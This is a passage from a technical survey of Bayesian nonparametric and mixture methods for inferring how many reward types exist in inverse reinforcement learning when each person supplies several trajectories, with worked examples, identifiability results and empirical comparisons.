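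Tying a person to one type only partly resembles those models, in which each new measurement adds parameters and the growing penalty on them can force everything into one cluster. A longer record of someone's behaviour adds no reward weights, so a tied model should not put everyone in one cluster unless people really do behave alike. The more realistic danger is that it drifts towards a separate type for each person, and Chandra and colleagues' result suggests that no adjustment to the restaurant process will prevent this.

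### Spurious types and types that are too fine

A courier who takes the first action 71% of the time may have a slightly different reward from colleagues who take it 70% of the time. A separate type for that courier would then reflect a real difference in reward, but it would probably be useless to a company that wants to design three versions of its navigation software.

*What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) distinguishes realist aims, discovering a real structure, from constructive aims, dividing the data for a practical purpose. The company's aim is constructive, and a count of twenty types would be accurate but would not serve its purpose. A psychologist who believes that people fall into a few distinct kinds has a realist aim. For the psychologist, a count that rises with every extra month of data is evidence that the kinds may not exist, or that the likelihood is wrong. Miller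 and Harrison similarly warn that a "true" number of components can be meaningless for some data, though not for recordings of several neurons, which come from a definite number of sources.

The economists Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2021) accept the growth in K and make use of it. In *Discretizing Unobserved Heterogeneity*, they assume that people differ continuously and treat groups as a convenient approximation. They summarise each person's record by a few averages, group people with similar averages, and estimate separate model parameters for each group. They choose the smallest K for which the spread of the averages within groups is no larger than the noise in one person's averages (or a chosen fraction of it). Fewer groups would hide differences that the data can reveal, and many more would mostly separate people by noise.

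Longer records contain less noise, so this rule also gives more groups as m grows. Suppose a large population has rates spread evenly between 60% and 80%, with 40 steps per trajectory. The rule gives roughly three groups with ten trajectories per person and eight or nine with 100. This population has no distinct kinds of people, so the number of groups reflects only how finely the data can divide a continuous range.

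A tied Dirichlet process mixture fitted to the same people would also find more types with 100 trajectories than with ten, and a reader could easily mistake the increase for a discovery. Reporting m alongside K would make this less likely. If small differences do not matter for the analysis, the analyst can merge types that predict nearly the same behaviour, or use a model that allows some variation within a type.

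### Records that mix several people

If two people share a car and one follows A while the other follows B, their record will be the same as that of the people who followed both rewards in the example above, and a tied model will give the car a blended type. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* treats one expert who switches and several experts who take turns as the same problem, which is reasonable if the goal is only to learn the rewards. An analyst who wants to count types of people needs to know whether one person or several produced the data.

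Many workplace logs identify the sorting station, delivery van or robot arm, but not the people operating it, who change with every shift. If the operators' shares of the time differ between stations, a model that ties each station to one type may find several blended types that reflect the staff rota rather than any individual's preferences.

Attributing a few trips to the wrong person matters more in long records. Suppose a driver who always follows A lends the car for one trip in ten to someone who follows B. With the ten-step trips used above, first actions make up 82% of the driver's record instead of 90%. After ten trips, a new type has an advantage of 0.6 nats over type A, below the 2.3 it needs when ten other people are in type A, so the loan doesn't change the number of types. After 40 trips the advantage is 8.8 nats, and the car will probably get an extra type of its own.

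Trajectory-level clustering avoids this problem because it doesn't use names. It assigns the borrowed trips to B, and only a later tally of types by driver would be wrong. Duplicate identities can even help a tied model when each identity matches a different aim. If a courier uses a work account for deliveries and a private one at weekends, each account will have a fairly steady reward. The model will then recover both rewards correctly but count the courier as two people.

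## Models that allow some variation within a person

Trajectory-level clustering ignores who produced a trajectory, while tying does not let a person's reward vary at all. Several models fall between the two. Most of them give person i a personal distribution over rewards, Gᵢ, from which each of that person's trajectories draws its reward:

rᵢⱼ ~ Gᵢ

This is trajectory-level clustering if everyone has the same Gᵢ, and tying if each Gᵢ puts all its probability on a single reward. "Type" means different things in the models between these two, so their type counts are not directly comparable.

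| Model | What it assumes about a person | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Type plus deviations | One typical reward, with small departures from it | Groups of people with similar typical rewards |
| Personal mix of shared types | A mix of rewards that is the person's own | Rewards that anyone follows on any occasion |
| Nested clustering | One of a few common mixes | Mixes and rewards, separately |
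| Splitting penalty | Usually one reward, sometimes another | Rewards, given the chosen penalty |
| Change points | One reward for a stretch of time, then another | Periods |

### A typical reward with small deviations

A driver may dislike tolls a little more on some days than on others. To allow for this, keep one label per person, cᵢ, but let the reward weights behind each trajectory depart slightly from those of the type. For a person of type k,

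wᵢⱼ = μₖ + eᵢⱼ, where eᵢⱼ ~ N(0, Σ_W)

Here μₖ is the type's typical list of weights and Σ_W sets the size of the deviations. The tied sampler still works if we replace each p(τᵢⱼ|rₖ) with its average over the possible deviations. One unusual trip then counts less against the person's type. Setting Σ_W to zero gives the tied model again.

A tied model that allows daily variation still drifts towards one type per person as records get longer, because daily deviations average out, leaving the lasting differences between people. In the earlier example, a person who chose the first of two actions 72% of the time separated from a group at 70% after about 190 trajectories. Adding daily deviations with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the log-odds of the first action, or about two percentage points, raises that number by only about a tenth.

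What helps is a second deviation, bᵢ, that stays with the person:

wᵢⱼ = μₖ + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ, where bᵢ ~ N(0, Σ_B)

If bᵢ also has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the log-odds, the person at 72% never separates from the type. The boundary for separating is near 77%. For someone at 75%, the odds settle at about 17 to 1 in favour of staying in the type, however long the record. For someone at 80%, they settle at about 4,300 to 1 in favour of a new type.

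K is now the number of groups whose typical rewards differ by more than Σ_B allows, so the choice of Σ_B partly determines K. With a wide enough normal distribution, one type could cover the whole population. The model also fits poorly when someone alternates between two very different rewards, because it would assign that person a blended type with large deviations on either side.

### What choice modellers found

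Transport researchers already use the one-type version of this model. A mixed logit is a softmax choice model whose taste weights vary randomly, usually following a normal distribution. The standard version lets the weights vary between people but holds them constant across one person's choices. Hess and Rose (2009), in *Allowing for intra-respondent variations in coefficients estimated on repeated choice data*, questioned that assumption and added variation within each respondent. They argued that people's preferences may shift even during a survey, for instance because respondents who are still learning the task consider only some of the attributes. Hess and Train (2011), in *Recovery of inter- and intra-personal heterogeneity using mixed logit models*, noted that little was known about how well such models recover variation in tastes from finite samples.

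In *Bayesian estimator for Logit Mixtures with inter- and intra-consumer heterogeneity*, Becker, Danaf and colleagues (2018) tested this with simulated car buyers. Each of the 2,000 buyers made eight choices between three cars and buying nothing. The weights on a car's size and on electric power varied between buyers and from choice to choice, while the other weights varied only between buyers. Becker and colleagues fitted models with and without the within-person variation, then predicted eight new choices by the same buyers.

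| Within-person spread relative to between-person spread | p-value for adding within-person variation | Average probability given to the new choices, without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.657 | 0.654 |
| Half | 0.02 | 0.646 | 0.646 |
| Equal | below 0.001 | 0.615 | 0.616 |
| Double | below 0.001 | 0.535 | 0.540 |

The test detected the variation reliably once it was large, but predictions hardly improved. They improved noticeably, from 0.330 to 0.366, only when the within-person spread was ten times the between-person spread.

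Leaving out within-person variation distorted the estimates. When the spread of that variation was doubled, the model without it put the between-person standard deviation for the weight on electric power at 0.59, while the fuller model recovered the true value of 0.52. Becker and colleagues conclude that the simpler model mistakes variation within people for variation between them. That is worrying for anyone counting types of people, but the pattern did not hold for the weight on size, where the simpler model underestimated the between-person standard deviation, at 0.89 instead of 0.99.

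Small amounts of within-person variation were hard to estimate. At half the spread, the sampler had not converged on the figure for electric power after a million iterations, and two runs produced estimates 43% apart.

The same team then analysed a week of GPS records from Basel, in which 357 people made 10,202 choices between driving, public transport, cycling and walking. Letting the weight on travel time vary within people raised the log-likelihood from −9,909 to −9,508. This is a large gain for one extra parameter, but it is only 0.04 nats per choice and measures fit to the same data rather than prediction. The estimated spread within a person was as large as the spread between people. When the weight was one standard deviation above a person's norm, that person valued an hour at 2.3 times their usual amount. Allowing this variation also raised the estimated median value of an hour from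 8.11 to 13.87 Swiss francs. Becker and colleagues note that GPS records contain limited information about each trip, so part of the variation may come from unrecorded circumstances.

*Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models* reports a cleaner test of prediction, because the researchers simulated the data and could compare each predicted probability with the true one. Two thirds of the variation in tastes was between people and one third was within them. With 1,000 people making 16 choices each, modelling both kinds of variation reduced the average error for new people from 0.43 to 0.27 percentage points, but the error for new choices by the same people was 2.9 points with either model. The researchers attribute this to such models pulling each person's estimated tastes towards the population average, a bias that persisted even with 16 choices per person.

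Their simulation also shows that the within-person part is harder to estimate. With the standard sampler, the error in the within-person variances and covariances was roughly twice that in the between-person ones, even though the within-person variances were half as large. Fitting both parts took 204 minutes, compared with 26 for the between-person part alone, partly because the researchers ran the larger model for four times as many iterations.

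These results give little support to the premise, described in *Evaluating the predictive abilities of mixed logit models*, that modelling both kinds of variation helps recommender systems predict an individual's choices. In *Flexibility without foresight*, Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025) use theory and two case studies to argue that mixture models in general, including those with discrete classes, fit the data better but do not forecast better. Their one exception is a forecast that conditions on the person's own earlier choices, which is a reason to keep demonstrators' names in the data.

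The two kinds of variation should be easier to separate with an inverse reinforcement learning model than in the mixed logit studies, where each occasion supplies a single choice. If a person faced the same two options every time, a steady 70% preference for one and a preference that varied daily around 70% would give identical data. The analyst can separate them only because the options differ between occasions, and only by relying on the assumed distributions. A trajectory with 40 informative steps gives much more information about that day's reward. If a person chooses the first of two actions at a steady rate of 70%, the share of steps on which they choose it has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points across trajectories. If the rate also varies between trajectories, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the figure is 12.

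### A personal mix of shared types

The hierarchical Dirichlet process suits people who follow several distinct rewards in different proportions. It has two levels:

G₀ ~ DP(α₀, H), Gᵢ ~ DP(α, G₀), rᵢⱼ ~ Gᵢ

G₀ is a list of rewards for the whole population, with a share qₖ for each. Every Gᵢ uses rewards from that list but has its own shares. When α is very large, everyone's mix is close to G₀, which gives trajectory-level clustering. As α approaches zero, each person keeps to one reward, which gives tying. The probability that a trajectory belongs to an existing type is

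P(cᵢⱼ = k) ∝ (nᵢₖ + αqₖ) p(τᵢⱼ|rₖ)

where nᵢₖ counts only person i's other trajectories in type k. Trajectory-level clustering made a driver's ambiguous tenth trip ten times as likely to join other people's trips as the driver's own nine. With α = 0.1, and even if the other people's type has a 90% share in G₀, such a trip is about 100 times as likely to stay with the driver's own.

Having two concentration parameters also lets the prior make trajectories from one person much more likely to share a type than trajectories from different people, which a single α could not do. With α₀ = 1 and α = 0.1, one person's ten trajectories all share a type with prior probability 0.88, while two trajectories from different people share one with probability 0.5. The expected number of types for 20 people with ten trajectories each is 3.8, close to the 3.6 expected when all of a person's trajectories must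 have the same type.

K here is the number of rewards that anyone follows, not the number of kinds of people. In the earlier population, where some people always follow A, some always follow B and some follow each equally often, the model should find two types, whereas tying found three. Denti, Camerlenghi and colleagues (2020), in *A Common Atom Model for the Bayesian Nonparametric Analysis of Nested Data*, point out that the hierarchical Dirichlet process describes each unit's distribution flexibly but does not sort the units into clusters. Here the units are people, each with a slightly different mix of rewards, so an analyst who wants groups of people has to form them afterwards.

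### Clustering people by their whole mix

The nested Dirichlet process does sort people into groups, which I will call classes to keep them apart from reward types.

 

Everyone in a class has the same mix of rewards. Person i belongs to class g with probability π_g, and then

Gᵢ = G*_g, where G*_g puts probability ω_gk on reward r_gk, and r_gk ~ H

Both the π's and the ω's follow Dirichlet process priors, so the analyst does not fix the number of classes or rewards in advance. This seems well suited to finding both how many kinds of people there are and how many rewards they follow.

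Unfortunately, it fails when two classes have a reward in common. Camerlenghi, Dunson and colleagues (2018), in *Latent nested nonparametric priors*, prove that if two groups share even one value, the posterior treats their whole distributions as identical. The reason is in the subscripts. Each class draws its own rewards r_gk from H, and two independent draws from a smooth distribution are never exactly equal. Two people can therefore share a reward only if they are in the same class. For two people, the prior probability of a grouping of their trajectories is

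P(grouping) = π₁ P(grouping | same mix) + (1 − π₁) P(grouping | different mixes)

where π₁ is the prior probability that the two have the same mix. The last term is zero whenever any type contains trajectories from both people.

Camerlenghi and colleagues illustrate this with two samples of 100 numbers. Half of each sample came from a normal distribution centred on 5. The other half came from a normal distribution centred on 10 in one sample and on 0 in the other. A close relative of the nested Dirichlet process failed in one of two ways: it either fitted each sample well but did not identify the common component, or identified the component but gave both samples the same three-peaked distribution.

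Either outcome gives a wrong count when the model is used to infer reward types. Suppose some drivers alternate between rewards A and B and others between A and C. The model may list A twice and report four rewards instead of three. Otherwise it will combine the two groups into one class that supposedly follows A, B and C. An analyst who sees two nearly identical rewards in different classes should suspect that the model has duplicated one reward before concluding that people differ.

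Camerlenghi and colleagues' own fix builds each group's distribution from a part that all groups share and a part that may differ. *Flexible clustering via hidden hierarchical Dirichlet priors* (2022) calls this approach computationally infeasible for more than two samples. *Advances in Bayesian random partition models* (2023) says that it also requires the shared components to have the same weights in every population. That would be a strange restriction for drivers who follow A in different proportions. *The semi-hierarchical Dirichlet Process and its application to clustering homogeneous distributions* (2020) offers another fix.

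The common atoms model of Denti and colleagues is simpler. It gives every class the same list of rewards and lets only the shares differ:

G*_g puts probability ω_gk on reward rₖ, and rₖ ~ H

The only change is that the reward has lost its subscript g. Two classes can now share a reward and remain distinct, as Denti and colleagues prove. Given the rewards and shares, the probability of everything that a person in class g did is

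p(Dᵢ|g) = ∏ⱼ Σₖ ω_gk p(τᵢⱼ|rₖ)

The sum over rewards is inside the product over trajectories, so each trajectory can follow a different reward while the person stays in one class. In the population where each person follows A, B or both, there are two rewards and three classes, and this model can recover both numbers. It requires enough trajectories from each person to estimate that person's mix.

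The standard prior has a drawback for people who mostly keep to one reward. Let α control the number of classes and κ the spread of shares within a class. Two trajectories from one person match with prior probability 1/(1 + κ). From Denti and colleagues' formula, two trajectories from different people match with probability

[1/(1 + κ) + α/(1 + 2κ)] / (1 + α)

With α = 1 and κ = 0.1, these probabilities are 91% and 87%. A prior that makes each individual consistent therefore also makes individuals alike, because rewards early in the common list tend to get the largest share in every class. This mattered less to Denti and colleagues, who developed the model to compare the gut bacteria of 38 people and expected the distributions to be similar.

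A variant in Denti and D'Angelo (2025) avoids the problem by fixing a maximum number of rewards, L, and treating them all symmetrically. With L = 10 and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.01 for the shares, the two probabilities become 92% and 51%. Some rewards can go unused, so L only needs to be larger than the number expected. Their software, *sanba*, accepts only normally distributed measurements, so an analyst would have to write the version with a softmax likelihood.

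A newer extension, *Nested Atoms Model with Application to Clustering Big Population-Scale Single-Cell Data* (2026), also uses information about the individuals themselves to form the classes. Its application combines people's genetic data with measurements of their cells. A transport analyst might combine drivers' occupations with their trips, which could help when each driver has supplied only a few trips.

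### A penalty for splitting a person

A simpler approach is to keep trajectory-level clustering and make it costly to divide a person's trajectories. Let S be the number of pairs of trajectories that come from the same person but have different labels. The prior on the labels becomes

P(c) ∝ P(c|α) exp(−λS)

With λ = 0, this is ordinary trajectory-level clustering. In the label update, each of the person's other trajectories in a type multiplies the probability of joining it by exp(λ):

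P(cᵢⱼ = k) ∝ nₖ exp(λnᵢₖ) p(τᵢⱼ|rₖ)

This takes one extra line of code, but λ is hard to set. Suppose a type contains only one person's trajectories and α = 1. With λ = 0.5 and nine other trajectories in the type, the tenth needs an advantage of 6.7 nats to open a new type, compared with 2.2 without the penalty. With 99 others, it needs 54. The same λ can therefore be a mild penalty for short records but effectively tie a person's trajectories together in long ones, unless the analyst divides λ by m − 1.

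Raising λ also pushes different people into the same type, as happens when tying is imposed on a prior that counts trajectories. The resulting number of rewards, K, is specific to one setting of λ, so the analyst should report how it changes at others. The hierarchical Dirichlet process also favours a person's own types, but without pushing different people together, so it seems the better choice for anyone able to implement it.

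The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, or PRISM, trains its neural network with two related penalties, which discourage the probabilities of the aims from changing between neighbouring steps of a trajectory. For the mice in the labyrinth, this produced continuous stretches whose boundaries matched visits to the water port and the entrance. The paper sets both penalties to zero in its other experiments and describes them as a training aid, not as a prior on how often aims change. The estimated number of switches therefore depends in part on a setting chosen for each dataset.

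### Rewards that change in order

None of the models so far uses the order of a person's trajectories. If someone's aims change only occasionally, trajectories from the same period should share a reward. A method called NS-Σ-GIRL, which extends Ramponi and colleagues' approach, uses this. It takes one person's trajectories in order, τ₁, …, τₘ, and divides them into R periods, choosing the boundaries and the reward weights to maximise

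Σ_g Σⱼ log p(τⱼ|w_g)

where the outer sum runs over the periods and the inner one over the trajectories in period g. The likelihood is the gradient-based one described earlier. The method finds a reward for every possible stretch of consecutive trajectories, then uses dynamic programming to pick the best division.

Its developers considered treating each trajectory as if it came from a separate expert and clustering the results. They rejected this because a reward estimated from one trajectory would be very noisy, and because the clusters could combine periods that are far apart, which they thought unrealistic for someone whose aims change in sequence. Grouping only consecutive trajectories also leaves far fewer possibilities. There are 635,376 ways to divide 65 years into five consecutive periods, but about 2 × 10⁴³ ways to sort them into five groups if the years in a group need not be consecutive.

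Those 65 years of data come from the dam on Lake Como in northern Italy and cover 1946 to 2010. The operator decides each day how much water to release. Storing water serves farms downstream in summer but raises the risk of flooding in the city of Como. The developers treated each year as one trajectory and gave the reward three features, with weights that add up to 1.

| Period | Flood control | Water demand | Drought risk |
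|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–2010, as one period | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 1960–1988 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 1989–2002 | 0.94 | 0.06 in total with drought risk | |
| 2003–2010 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The method also found two earlier periods, 1946–1949 and 1950–1959, which the developers interpret as years of learning to run the new dam. They link the change in 1989 to a record flood in 1987, and the change in 2003 to severe droughts in 2003, 2005 and 2006. The single-period weights are a blend that describes none of the last three periods well.

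The story is plausible, but the developers chose the number of periods themselves instead of inferring it with a model. The fit improved greatly from one period to two and then more slowly. They judged four or five suitable and preferred five because they could interpret it. They also wonder why the flood period starts in 1989 and not in 1988, and they warn that the results depend heavily on the choice of features. One person probably didn't run the dam for all 65 years, so some of the changes may reflect a new operator instead of a change of mind.

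R is the number of periods, so it increases even when someone returns to an earlier reward. This is reasonable for a dam operator who adapts to a drier climate, but a driver who wants speed on workdays and scenery at weekends would need two new periods every week.

The same developers also studied ten people driving on a simulated highway, assuming that each person's reward stayed the same. Each person supplied 50 trajectories of 40 seconds. The developers knew who had driven each trajectory and used Ramponi and colleagues' tied method with four types. Three drivers kept to the right lane and overtook slow vehicles. Five cared mainly about speed and rarely used the right lane, and the other two each had a type of their own. When the developers allowed more types, the extra ones had almost the same weights as existing ones, which is a useful sign that there were too many types.

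Grouping the drivers by their average behaviour, rather than by reward, put two of the fast drivers with the three careful ones and separated another driver from people with the same aims. This supports clustering by reward, although nobody knows the drivers' true rewards. The study cannot show whether tying each driver to one reward was right, because the developers did not test whether any driver's reward varied. They found one driver's actions much harder to predict than the others', and suggested that this person responded less consistently to the same situation. A driver who followed more than one reward could also be hard to predict.

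### Switching back and forth

A Markov chain on the labels allows returns to an earlier reward. The probability of the next label depends on the present one:

P(cᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ = k | cᵢⱼ = h) = A_hk

Large values of A_kk make rewards persist, and K is the number of distinct rewards, regardless of how often the person switches between them. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning applies such a chain to the steps within a trajectory. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this work to repeated public goods games, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common pot. Earlier models assumed that players had one fixed reward and learned from experience how to earn it. A change in a player's contributions could instead come from a change in what the player wants.

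The chain has no memory beyond the present label, so it cannot represent an urge that builds up. The PRISM paper tested this in a small grid where a simulated walker's probability of giving up on its goal rose by 15 percentage points each time it met a barrier. PRISM's network, which keeps a summary of the trajectory so far, predicted new trajectories best. The Markov chain came close, but it was less accurate at recovering the reward for giving up. On the mouse data, PRISM's log-likelihood on new trajectories was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for an earlier method that remembers only a fixed number of past locations.

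Even so, the three aims that PRISM found in the mice are weak evidence that there were exactly three. The fit kept improving as the researchers allowed more aims, but they chose three because the gains levelled off from four onwards and the earlier method had used three. The network also pooled 238 trajectories from ten mice without using the animals' identities, so the results do not show whether some mice spent more time exploring than others.

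Aims may also change gradually. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) lets the reward weights vary with time, r(s,a,t) = φ(s,a)·w(t), and recovers them from the changing weights on a set of recurring behaviour patterns. Such a model can track a steady increase in an animal's thirst, whereas a model with discrete types has to divide the increase into steps. Longer records would allow finer steps, and therefore more types.

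## How many trajectories per person are needed

Each additional trajectory from a person gives a tied model more evidence about that person's one label, whereas a trajectory-level model must infer a separate label for the new trajectory and may get it wrong. The difference is clearest when the reward types are known and only the labels are uncertain.

### Assigning people to known types

Suppose there are two equally common types. Take the log of a trajectory's probability under its true type divided by its probability under the other type, and let D be the average of this log-ratio in nats. If the log-ratio is roughly normal, its variance must be 2D. (Over trajectories from the true type, the inverse ratio averages exactly 1, and a normal log-ratio with mean D satisfies this only if its variance is 2D.)

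Tying adds up m of these log-ratios, so the total has mean mD and variance 2mD. The person ends up in the wrong type if the total is negative, which happens with probability

P(wrong type) = Φ(−√(mD/2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With independent labels, each trajectory has its own chance e = Φ(−√(D/2)) of a wrong label. The person avoids a split only if all m labels are right or all are wrong, so

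P(split) = 1 − (1 − e)ᵐ − eᵐ

| Trajectories per person | Wrong type under tying, D = 0.5 | Split with separate labels, D = 0.5 | Wrong type under tying, D = 2 | Split with separate labels, D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| 2 | 24% | 43% | 8% | 27% |
| 4 | 16% | 76% | 2% | 50% |
| 10 | 6% | 98% | 0.1% | 82% |

These figures describe hard assignments between two existing types, so K stays at two despite the splits. A sampler that draws labels in proportion to their posterior probability will make more errors in any one sweep, up to twice as many.

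A D of 0.5 is weak evidence. If one type takes the first of two actions 60% of the time and the other takes it 40% of the time, each choice contributes an average of 0.081 nats to D, so six choices give a D of about 0.49. Counting the possible outcomes exactly gives an error of 32%, so the normal approximation works well even for short trajectories.

Under tying, the error depends only on the product mD. An error of 5% requires about 5.4 nats in total and an error of 1% requires 10.8, which at D = 0.5 means 11 and 22 trajectories. With separate labels, keeping the chance of splitting a person with ten trajectories down to 5% requires about 13 nats from each trajectory, or roughly 160 of the choices just described.

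How an analyst divides a continuous record can therefore matter a great deal when each trajectory is labeled separately. If the analyst treats 60 consecutive choices by one person as a single trajectory, it gets the wrong label 6% of the time. If the analyst divides them into ten trajectories of six choices, the error rate is still 6% when all ten must share a label, but labeling each one separately splits the person between reward types 98% of the time.

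An analyst who has clustered trajectories can still assign each person to the type that holds most of their trajectories. With ten trajectories per person, D = 0.5 and ties broken at random, this vote is wrong 11% of the time, compared with 6% when all of a person's trajectories are tied to one type. The vote does worse because it gives a trajectory that barely favors one type the same weight as a trajectory that clearly favors one.

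### Learning the types as well as the labels

The analyst usually has to learn the types too. With too few observations per person, two different populations can produce exactly the same data, and recording more people will not help distinguish the populations.

In *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, Vandermeulen and Scott (2015) study groups of observations, which correspond to people here, and allow each type to have any distribution of behaviour. They prove that 2K − 1 observations per person always identify a mixture of K types, meaning that no other mixture with K or fewer types would produce the same data. They also prove that for every K there is a mixture that 2K − 2 observations per person fail to identify.

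For choices between two actions, identifying K types takes 2K − 1 choices per person, one for each unknown. Suppose everyone faces the same choice and each type takes the first action with its own probability. The unknowns are then the K probabilities and K − 1 of the types' population shares, since the shares sum to one. If each person makes n choices, the data determine the first n moments of the probability across people (its average, the average of its square, and so on). Solving for 2K − 1 unknowns takes 2K − 1 moments, and therefore that many choices per person. With two types, for example, there are two probabilities and one free share, so three choices per person are needed.

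Two choices are not enough to distinguish these populations:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Types | Half take the first action 30% of the time, half 70% | 80% of people take it 40% of the time, 20% of people 90% |
| First action in both of two choices | 29% | 29% |
| In one of two | 42% | 42% |
| In neither of two | 29% | 29% |
| First action in all of three choices | 18.5% | 19.7% |
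| In two of three | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| In one of three | 31.5% | 35.1% |
| In none of three | 18.5% | 17.3% |

A third choice separates the populations, but only slightly. If population 1 is the true one, it takes about 600 people making three choices each, or about 16 making ten each, for the data to favour it by 20 to 1 on average. The theorem assumes an unlimited supply of people, so 2K − 1 is a minimum for this kind of data and a poor target for a real study.

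Fewer observations suffice if the types' distributions meet extra conditions. Types are linearly independent if no type's distribution is a weighted sum of the others', with negative weights allowed. They are jointly irreducible if a weighted sum of their distributions that includes a negative weight is never a valid distribution. This holds, for example, if each type sometimes does something that no other type ever does. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022), in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, list what each condition requires:

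| Condition on the types | Observations per person to exclude other mixtures with K or fewer types | To exclude mixtures with any number of types |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2K − 1 | 2K |
| Linearly independent | 3 | 4 |
| Jointly irreducible | 2 | 2 |

The last column matters more when K is unknown, because with only 2K − 1 observations per person, a mixture with more types may fit the data just as well. The analyst then depends on the prior to favour the simpler mixture.

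Ritchie, Vandermeulen and Scott (2020), in *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations*, give a method that recovers jointly irreducible types from pairs of observations. Its guarantee does not carry over to reward types, because joint irreducibility fails for the softmax model whenever the number of possible trajectories is finite. Every trajectory then has a positive probability under every type, so one can increase one type's probabilities by a tiny proportion, subtract the same proportion of another type's, and still have a valid distribution, which joint irreducibility rules out. Ritchie et al. do think the 2K − 1 bound is probably pessimistic in practice.

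Linear independence is much more plausible for trajectories. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher prove that if every set of k types is linearly independent, then

(2K − 1)/(k − 1)

observations per person, rounded up, identify the mixture, and that no smaller number always works. They also show that if one observation has d possible outcomes, d distributions chosen at random are almost certain to be linearly independent. The requirement thus depends heavily on how much one observation can reveal. With ten types, a choice between two actions allows only k = 2 and calls for 19 observations per person. A choice among four actions calls for seven, and a choice among ten or more calls for three.

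A whole trajectory has an enormous number of possible outcomes, so even with many types, three trajectories per person should normally be enough in principle, or four if K is unknown.

All these theorems treat a person's observations as independent draws from one distribution. This excludes both habit and changes of reward between trajectories. If a courier repeats yesterday's route without thinking, ten trips may contain little more information than one.

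### When one trajectory can be enough

A trajectory is already a group of choices made under one reward, provided the reward stays fixed within it. A trajectory-level model can therefore discover reward types without knowing who produced each trajectory.

Economists have studied the same question for panels, in which they observe each person over several periods. *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2009) shows that three periods can be enough if people's circumstances change in the same way for every type. The circumstances must also take at least as many values as there are types, and the types must respond to them differently enough. If people's choices depend directly on their earlier choices, six periods can be enough. A period corresponds to one step of a trajectory, so a 40-step trajectory is a long panel by this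 standard.

The assumption about circumstances fits inverse reinforcement learning, where transition probabilities do not depend on the reward. The condition on responses is harder to meet because a single trajectory may visit only a few states where the types behave differently.

A parametric model can reduce the requirement further. Wei and Nguyen (2021), in *Convergence of de Finetti's mixing measure in latent structure models*, point out that 2K − 1 is only an upper bound if the analyst assumes a particular family of distributions. Mixtures of normal distributions, for instance, are identifiable from a single observation per group. The softmax model with a linear reward is also restrictive, because six weights determine the probability of every action in every state of the simulated highway task, whereas the general theorems let those probabilities vary freely.

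This saving disappears if everyone faces the same choice between two actions, because a softmax type is then a single probability and the original count of unknowns applies. The saving also depends on people following the softmax rule.

### More people or more trajectories from each

Once everyone has supplied enough observations to identify the types, should an analyst with a limited budget record more people or record the same people more often? Wei and Nguyen show that the answer depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. For a mixture with known K, and ignoring logarithmic factors, they bound the errors at about

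- 1/√(total number of observations) for the parameters of each type, and
- 1/√(number of people) for the types' shares of the population.

In terms of convergence rates, another observation from someone already in the sample improves the estimated rewards as much as one from a new person, but it does not improve the estimated share of people with each reward type. These rates hold as the number of people grows while the number of observations per person stays bounded. With too few observations per person, the parameters may converge more slowly, even if the mixture is identifiable.

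The table assumes a budget of 200 trajectories, each treated as one observation, and D = 0.5. It also assumes tying and two known types, each making up half the population, except that the last column concerns a rarer type.

| People × trajectories each | Standard error of a type's share | People assigned to the wrong type | Chance that nobody in the sample has a type with a 5% share |
|---|---|---|---|
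| 200 × 1 | 8 points | 31% | below 0.1% |
| 100 × 2 | 8 points | 24% | 0.6% |
| 50 × 4 | 10 points | 16% | 8% |
| 20 × 10 | 12 points | 6% | 36% |
| 10 × 20 | 16 points | 1% | 60% |

Every row has 200 trajectories in total, so from the rates alone we would expect similar accuracy for the reward weights. But in a sample of this size, uncertain labels also make the reward estimates less accurate, which is a reason to have several trajectories per person.

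Uncertain labels also make the estimated share of each type less precise. If the analyst knew everyone's type, the standard error would be about 4 percentage points with 200 people and 16 with ten. With 200 people and one trajectory each, uncertainty about their types raises the standard error from 4 points to 8, so recording 100 people twice instead would barely increase it.

The last column matters most for estimating the number of types, since no method can find a type that nobody in the sample has. A sample of 20 people would miss a type with a 5% share about a third of the time. For these numbers, 50 people with four trajectories each looks like a reasonable compromise. Four is also the number of trajectories per person that linearly independent types require when K is unknown.

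A larger D makes it better to add people than to collect more trajectories from each. Two trajectories per person at D = 2 give more reliable type assignments than four at D = 0.5. With hundreds of trajectories per person, a tied model can create separate types for differences too small to matter.

### What the experiments varied

Choi and Kim's grid-world experiment comes closest to directly testing trajectory-level clustering. In each of ten random problems, three reward functions generated between 2 and 12 trajectories each, all 40 steps long. With few trajectories, the rewards learned by clustering were no better than those from separate analysis, but they improved as the number of trajectories grew. Choi and Kim plotted the clustering scores and the inferred number of types but did not state how many trajectories were needed for reliable clustering.

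The model ignores who produced each trajectory, so the experiment shows how results improve with more trajectories per reward type, but not whether those trajectories should come from the same person.

On the simulated highway, three trajectories from each of three drivers were nearly enough. The table gives averages over ten datasets. The F-score and the normalised mutual information are both 1 when the clusters match the drivers exactly. The last column shows how much value the best policy for the learned reward loses under a driver's true reward.

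| Method | Types found | F-score | Normalised mutual information | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each trajectory analysed separately | – | – | – | 0.52 |
| Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, at most three types | 2.2 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 4.53 |
| The same, at most six types | 3.1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Choi and Kim, uniform prior on weights | 3.3 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| Choi and Kim, normal prior on weights | 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.36 |

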